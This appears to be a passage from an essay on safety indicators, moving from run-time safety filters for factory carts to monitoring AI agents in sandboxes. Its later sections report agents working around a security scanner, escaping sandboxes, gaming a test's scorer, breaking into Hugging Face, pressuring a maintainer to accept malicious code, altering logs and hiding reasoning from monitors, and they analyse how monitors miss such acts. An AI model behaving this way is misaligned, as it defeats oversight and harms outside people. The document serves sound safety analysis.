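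These carts follow the rules and will not hit anything while the assumptions hold. But far more of their driving now depends on the assumptions being right. If one ramp is too steep, the cart is close to the trigger in 121 hours out of 1,000 instead of 19. Bunching near the trigger and a shrinking assumption margin are therefore much more worrying together than either is alone.

A team that penalises interventions in training should not treat a low intervention count as independent evidence of safety, because the controller was trained to keep that count low. The low end of the safety margin distribution is better evidence, provided the reward doesn't include that too.

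### Controllers that rely on the filter

A network that has always trained with a filter may never learn to stay safe without one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues tested this in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) by training 880 controllers and evaluating them with the filter on and off. The controllers had to keep a pendulum upright in one task and dock one spacecraft with another without approaching too fast in the others. The table gives success rates for one training algorithm and one type of filter, averaged over ten random seeds.

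| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers sometimes come to depend on the filter, that chance differences between training runs affect which ones do, and that a penalty makes this dependence less likely. However, the penalised controllers in two-dimensional docking still did much worse without the filter.

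A result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) links reliance to the intervention rate. For runs of a given length,

$$P(\text{violation, filter off}) \le P(\text{violation, filter on}) + P(\text{at least one intervention}).$$

The controller behaves the same with or without the filter until the filter first intervenes. So if the filter intervenes in 4 of 1,000 one-hour runs, switching it off can add at most 0.4 percentage points to the share of runs with a violation. In the two-dimensional docking task, the unpenalised controllers' success rate fell by 58 percentage points without the filter, so the filter must have intervened in at least 58% of their runs.

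A low intervention rate therefore suggests that the network relies little on the filter, but only in the conditions where the carts recorded that rate. On new routes, a network that rarely needed the filter may need it often. Before each release, the engineers should run the network in simulation with the filter off, including on the new routes, and track the difference in violations from one release to the next.

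Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume the filter is always on, and they regard reliance on it as harmless in that case. That is reasonable for a reliable filter that never changes. But *Turning Safety into Competence* treats it as critical that a controller keeps the filter it trained with, so updating only the filter can affect an unchanged network. When the carts' engineers raise the disturbance bound to 0.7 m/s², they should retrain or at least retest the network.

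Interventions can also cause trouble. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) studied robots that learned tasks by imitating demonstrations. A filter based on control barrier functions often pushed the robots into situations unlike any in the demonstrations, and they struggled to recover. With a filter that slowed them along their planned path instead, the robots had a 51% higher success rate in simulation. The log should therefore include how long the network takes to return to normal driving after an intervention, and whether another intervention follows.

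These experiments mostly measured violations, rewards and success over short tests. They show that bunching and reliance are worth looking for, but not how quickly either develops in use, because none of them followed a deployed fleet for months.

### Run-time monitoring in guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed guaranteed safe AI, expect some assumptions in a world model to hold only part of the time. They therefore want people to be able to audit the model, or monitor the relevant parts of it, while the system runs. If a monitor finds signs that the model is inaccurate, it disables the AI, and a trustworthy backup has to bring the system to a safe state. Their example is a self-driving car, whose controller can't safely be switched off while the car is moving. The backup there satisfies fewer safety rules and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

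They also suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. The factory could approve each release for four weeks and renew the approval only if the assumption margin is at least 20%. This would turn an indicator that somebody has to remember to check into a condition for continued operation.

Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the approach only moves the problem, because developers must still convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather they spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson similarly notes that engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run correctly, but not that the lander would land.

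*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson and answers these objections. A model can be safe to rely on without being exact. If it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, the prediction can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. The reply also describes a table-tennis robot whose designers represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This approximation has no certified error bound, but a monitor could detect when the ball's real motion departs from the model and switch to a backup.

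One reply to the complaint that proofs will cover only short periods is that short periods can be enough. In one version of the Simplex architecture, the verifier only needs to show that the backup could still recover the system after the next two steps. A proponent of formal verification, commenting on Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts most of his specific points but expects formal methods to become more practical as AI systems improve at mathematics, and more necessary as adversaries become more powerful.

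The reply is persuasive for quantities a robot can measure, such as a cart's acceleration. It also makes the guarantee depend on whether the bounds are wide enough, which the assumption margin measures. But if a monitor switches to the backup only after a violation, the switch may come too late, and the backup may need the same conditions as the main controller. On a ramp that is too steep, for example, the carts' backup has only the same brakes. Tracking the margin over months addresses both problems, because engineers can close the ramp before a cart has to stop on it.

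*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no finite formal verifier can certify every behaviour that complies with a policy, however much computing power it has. This limits a filter's usefulness more than its safety, because the filter can block any action it can't certify. Some of its interventions will therefore stop harmless actions.

Practical experience with physical systems may come slowly. Dalrymple led a programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British research funding agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. In an interview, ARIA (2025) described a change from controlling physical systems to a broader set of tools, including ones for verifying software and hardware. The programme has since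 concentrated on those tools and on cybersecurity.

### Harms missing from the specification

All five signals measure how well the system stays inside a specified boundary, so they provide no information about harms that the boundary doesn't cover.

Suppose a new release takes corners faster, and crates begin to slide off. The specification covers only collisions with stationary obstacles, so the filter does not intervene. The carts keep the same distances from obstacles, the ramps and brakes are unchanged, and every signal stays flat while the number of dropped crates rises from 3 a week to 9. If the average were still 3, a week with 9 or more would occur only about once in 260 weeks.

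Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a complete specification is hard to write. A measurable substitute for a vague idea such as harm may match people's judgement in ordinary conditions but stop matching it once a system optimises for the substitute. The reply to critics concedes that guaranteed safe AI suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, for which a formal definition of safety seems out of reach.

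Using AI to write the rules may add errors. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that automatic translations of ordinary language into formal rules are usually grammatical but often have the wrong meaning. A filter that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule could have a large safety margin and no interventions.

The factory therefore needs at least one measure of outcomes that doesn't depend on the specification or on the filter's sensors. Damage claims, staff complaints and repair bills are suitable, as long as people record them whether or not the filter's rules cover the event. These measures lag behind the events, so they may come too late for severe harms. Someone outside the software team can also watch a random sample of video each week and note anything that looks dangerous, even if no rule forbids it. If crates keep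 falling while all five signals stay flat, the engineers should look for a missing rule, such as a limit on cornering speed, and verify the filter again with that rule included.

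## Indicators for AI agents held inside permissions and sandboxes

The filter on a factory cart can calculate how many centimetres are left before the cart has to brake, but a language-model agent (an AI model that runs commands, opens web pages and edits files) has no such distance to measure. Its developers contain it with permissions, network rules and a *sandbox*, a computing environment cut off from other systems, but they have rarely proved that any of these will hold. In 2026, agents acted outside their limits in several incidents. In the most serious one, people had seen warnings for weeks without stopping the work.

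### A boundary without a distance

A network rule either blocks a request or lets it through, so the log of a blocked request doesn't show how close the agent was to getting past the rule.

The task is a weaker limit, because it usually exists only as a written instruction. An agent told to repair a billing program may also have permission to read the payroll files, in which case no software will block it from reading them.

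A barrier that checks each action separately can still miss what the actions do together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model worked around the scanner in steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI has since added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.

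A sandbox can also become less effective while the permissions stay the same, because one that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. In one test, OpenAI told the same model to post its results only to an internal channel. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results on a public site.

### Four measures

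A *tool call* is a single request by an agent to run a command, open a page or change a file. An operator can track four indicators, using tool calls as the unit of exposure.

| Measure | Definition | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Denied and out-of-scope actions | Actions that a barrier refused, and actions outside the task that no barrier refused, each per 1,000 tool calls | Repeated attempts at the same thing; actions nobody reviews |
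| Barriers left | Independent barriers still ahead of the agent when something stopped it | Barriers that share a component |
| Confirmed monitor flags | Alerts that a human reviewer judged correct, per 1,000 tool calls | A new monitor, or fewer reviewers |
| Detection time | Time from the action until someone responsible recognises it | Events that nobody ever detects |

A denied action is a demand on a safety fallback, so the cautions about counting overrides also apply. If an agent tries the same blocked download 40 times, the log should count one attempt and record the 40 tries separately. Out-of-scope actions that succeed leave no refusal in the log, so reviewers must look for them in a random sample of runs.

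The number of barriers left is the closest thing to a safety margin. Suppose an agent would have to pass a sandbox, a network rule, a login and a human approval to reach customer records. It leaves the sandbox but is stopped by the network rule, so the login and the approval are left. If the login runs on the same server as the network rule, an agent that took over the server would pass both, and the approval would be the only independent barrier left. If each independent barrier fails one time in ten, the agent has a 1% chance of getting past the remaining barriers in the first case and a 10% chance in the second.

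To interpret a monitor's flags, the operator needs to know what share of violations it misses. Testers can estimate this by planting harmless violations. Suppose the monitor catches 80 of 100 planted violations in January, and reviewers confirm 40 flags on real work. That implies about 50 real violations. In June it catches 50 of 100, and reviewers confirm 30 flags, which implies about 60. Confirmed flags have fallen by a quarter, while estimated violations have risen by a fifth. The estimate assumes that real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones, which is optimistic if the agent hides them.

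### Comparing one model version with the next

The rate of out-of-scope actions per tool call is a good measure for tracking one model version from week to week, but it can mislead when the model changes. Suppose an old model makes 50 calls on each of 1,000 tasks and takes 25 out-of-scope actions in total. A more persistent model makes 200 calls per task on the same tasks and takes 60. The rate per 1,000 calls falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the new model takes more than twice as many out-of-scope actions to do the same tasks.

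The best way to compare versions of a model is to count violations per run on a fixed set of tasks, with the same permissions and the same limit on how long the model may work. In its technical report on the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI found that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they could work.

The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. If misbehaviour followed the same pattern, raising the share of such tasks from 10% to 20% would increase it by about 80%, even if the model stayed the same.

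### What OpenAI saw before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI paused internal use of its long-running model because of incidents that included the publication on an outside site and the evasion of the scanner. It disclosed the pause on 20 July 2026, several weeks after it had rebuilt the safeguards and restored limited access. So at least some people at the company knew before the Hugging Face attack that a persistent model would look for ways out of its sandbox.

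OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of the earlier cases. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out. The low rating is reasonable because the damage would have been confined to one workspace, but this was a near miss with no barriers left to stop the command.

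Between 11 and 13 July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

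The table lists earlier events from OpenAI's report. The shared service in it supplied software to many agents at once.

| Date | Event | Who is reported to have known | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the shared service, and fails | Nobody | 64 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others | Nobody | 60 |
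| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service | An internal team, at about this time, sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool reports unusual scanning inside the research network | On-call staff trace it to the test and the message board, and advise that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | The service has failed under the agents' activity | Responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it | 6 |

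The May messages and internet access were precursors in the strict sense, because the agents that set up July's message board ran on a model that had trained while both were available. OpenAI believes that training reinforced the habit. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work also used exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face itself. OpenAI has found no connection between that incident and the July break-in, but it was a warning about the same hazard.

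The lead time was long enough to stop the test. OpenAI blocked it from running on 20 July, the same day it understood what was happening, and staff who knew of the activity on 26 May or 27 June had weeks in which to do the same. After the failure on 5 July, staff rebuilt the service overnight and removed the route the agents had used, but did not change the behaviour that had led the agents to it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route.

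Nobody had to stop the test, because there was no rule for what to do after a confirmed sandbox breach. OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond faster.

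OpenAI now expects the teams it alerts to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe flag is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitor of the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed the monitor further after the incident, and a fair test would use a case the monitor's designers had not seen.

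OpenAI found an even earlier signal when it reviewed the records of one training run, where the model had begun to probe its surroundings more often. The rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. Weighting the count by severity would have shown this change, which a plain count would have missed.

Not all of the signals were specific, however. OpenAI says that models in training commonly look for shortcuts, mostly by finding answers on public websites, so an alarm for every shortcut would sound constantly. An alarm for confirmed internet access from a sandbox meant to have none would be much narrower, and it would have sounded in May. How often such access occurs without an attack following is unknown, and the same gap limits what can be learned from Davis-Besse.

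There may have been another precursor. Fortune (2026) reports that agents, roughly half of them under names referring to OpenAI, also exchanged messages on a public German wiki. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The outside researchers who found the activity infer that OpenAI employees had learned of it and shut the agents down. The timing supports this inference but doesn't prove it.

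### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, had its own incident less than two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

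Counting denied actions would have revealed little here. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. The number of barriers left is a more informative indicator. In the worst case, the code was stopped by the judgement of a stranger whom AISI did not control. AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

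The rates need care as well:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would have produced a gap as large as the one between the first two models only about one time in fifty. The figures show that such behaviour can happen, but they are poor evidence of how often it does or which model is safer.

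The actions took place between 25 and 28 July and went undetected for up to three days. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert because data was leaving by an unusual route, and staff ended every run within an hour. OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion into Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the breach. An agent's access to a Medicare portal in June became known only in August.

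Analysts who add up such incidents also have to decide what counts as one. Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers, had a fault in one of its test scenarios, and several customers then disclosed incidents. Irregular maintains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that these all had the same cause. It has an interest in a low count, but the distinction between one cause and several disclosures is sound. A record should list the shared cause once, with the affected organisations under it, or the total will depend on how many customers a supplier has.

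### When the sensors degrade

Unlike a pressure gauge, a language model might behave differently when it is being inspected. If it recognises a test and acts more carefully there, its violation rate in tests will understate its rate in use. The error can also run the other way, because an agent that takes real people for part of an exercise may treat them worse. AISI cannot yet say when its agent understood that it was dealing with the real world.

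An operator can check whether a test is still a good indicator by comparing violation rates in the test with those in a reviewed sample of ordinary work. If the test rate falls from one version to the next while the rate in ordinary work stays the same, the test is probably becoming a worse indicator.

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning have a similar weakness. They worked well in hindsight on the Hugging Face agents because those models were very explicit about their attempts to deceive the scorer, but a later model may not be. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. Training can cause this. In 2025 Baker and colleagues found that a model penalised for reasoning about cheating could learn to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. A developer who trains a model against the monitor's flags will get fewer flags whether the model learns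 to stop cheating or to hide its reasoning, much as a cart trained to avoid interventions will have a low intervention count.

The logs can also become unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined were false in places, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs used by its scorers and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Either way, the count of violations should use at least one record that the agent cannot write to, such as network traffic logged outside the sandbox.

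Some monitors were not suited to detecting agents' activity. In a separate exercise, AISI let agents search a copy of its own systems for weaknesses, and a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of their activity, so an operator who relied on it would have recorded zero violations.

For these reasons, the share of planted violations that each monitor catches should have its own chart. Testers should keep some planted cases the same from year to year to show whether the monitor is getting worse. They should also add new cases that resemble recent incidents, because a monitor can keep catching every old kind of violation after agents have switched to new ones.

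### A hazard analysis of a coding agent

Most of these indicators concern what the agent does. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the organisation around it. They imagined an AI company whose staff use a coding agent internally, and based its safeguards on what real developers have published. The company limits access, monitors the agent automatically, has people review its code and runs at least some agents in sandboxes. The researchers then asked how people could still lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time.

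They used three methods from systems safety. One compares the published control structure with what a complete one would need, the second looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and the third for ways in which ordinary variation in the work could add up to a hazard. The first produced about 50 gaps, and several bear directly on drift:

- Nobody is named as responsible for the access policy, for reporting incidents, or for pausing or restricting the agent.
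- Reviewers check each change to the code separately, and nobody checks what the changes add up to.
- The published documents name someone who may expand the agent's use, but no one who may reduce it.
- Monitoring may lag by 30 minutes, during which an agent can do a great deal.

The Hugging Face agents posted an average of about 560 messages and files an hour on the message board, so a monitor with a half-hour delay would have been about 280 behind.

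Carlucci and colleagues caution that a company may have an owner for each of these tasks without publishing the name, and that other analysts using the same methods would probably have drawn up a different list. But the events of the summer fit their analysis fairly well. The on-call staff who saw the activity on 27 June let the test continue, and OpenAI's plan after the attack includes deciding who has the authority to pause a test.

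The analysis also suggests tracking how much an agent may do without asking, an indicator that does not depend on the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent can run 200 commands without approval, and staff add ten a month for good reasons and remove none. After a year it can run 320, a 60% increase that no reviewer approved as a whole. OpenAI similarly warns that security gaps often arise from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. An operator can count the approved commands, reachable network addresses and valid credentials each month, and require a named person to justify the totals.

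### Who has to report a near miss?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams. Wei and Heim count both harm and near misses as incidents. They found that only four jurisdictions had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea.

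The EU's AI Act requires companies to report *serious incidents*, which it defines as those that lead to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. An attempt that somebody stops in time leads to none of these, so the Act does not require companies to report it.

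California's law, SB 53, also mostly covers harm. Developers of the most advanced models must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. This last requirement covers some near misses. It may cover the Hugging Face agents, which tried to deceive an automatic scorer during a test of something else, but this is debatable. It would not cover the forbidden internet access in May unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI.

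So companies may keep to themselves the events that give the earliest warning. A simple extension of the rules would require a report whenever an agent reaches an outside system that its developer meant to block it from, whether or not harm follows. Such events leave records that are hard to explain away, and companies would need less judgement to identify them than to decide what counts as a "near miss".

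Wei and Heim found that reporting schemes rarely serve both to punish past harm and to learn from it, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. They use NASA's confidential aviation scheme as their model of one designed for learning. The existing public databases of AI incidents depend on volunteers and often lack the details needed to learn from a case.

METR and Redwood's investigators acknowledge that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced how they drafted and redacted their report, though they stand by their conclusions. Readers of reports from voluntary investigations should allow for some tact.

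### Can a baseline keep up with the models?

The best argument for borrowing from industrial safety is that the summer's events at OpenAI resemble those at Davis-Besse. In both cases, staff explained each signal, repaired the part that had failed and resumed work. A named owner, a limit fixed in advance and the authority to stop work would have helped in both places for the same reasons, and none of these measures depends on how language models work.

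One objection to control charts is that they need a stable baseline, and AI developers may replace a model before anyone has established one. A refinery's distillation tower stays much the same for decades, but a new model can differ from its predecessor in persistence, speed and skill at once. Last spring's violation rate may therefore be of little use in predicting this autumn's.

The objection is weaker for frequent events because agents generate data so quickly. If a company's agents make a million tool calls a day and barriers refuse one in 1,000, the company records 1,000 refusals a day. American nuclear plants would need well over a century to record as many precursors at their present rate. The company can also run the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks, which a refinery cannot do with its towers.

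The objection is stronger for rare, serious events. By the rule of three, a new version needs 3,000 independent runs without a serious violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 has one. That is feasible, but 122 runs would only show that the rate is below about 2.5%. The result also applies only to the tasks and permissions in the test. OpenAI's standard evaluations had missed the failures that led to its pause because they were not designed for a model that keeps working for days.

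Industrial methods also usually assume that hazards don't adapt to safeguards. But after one route was closed, the agents at OpenAI found another within days. A falling count after a route is closed is therefore weaker evidence of safety for agents than it would be in an industrial plant.

Changing the model has the least effect on measures of the agent's surroundings: how much the agent may do without approval, how many independent barriers restrict it, what share of planted violations the monitors catch and how long people take to respond. Operators can keep these baselines across versions, but they should review the limits whenever a more capable model arrives. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.
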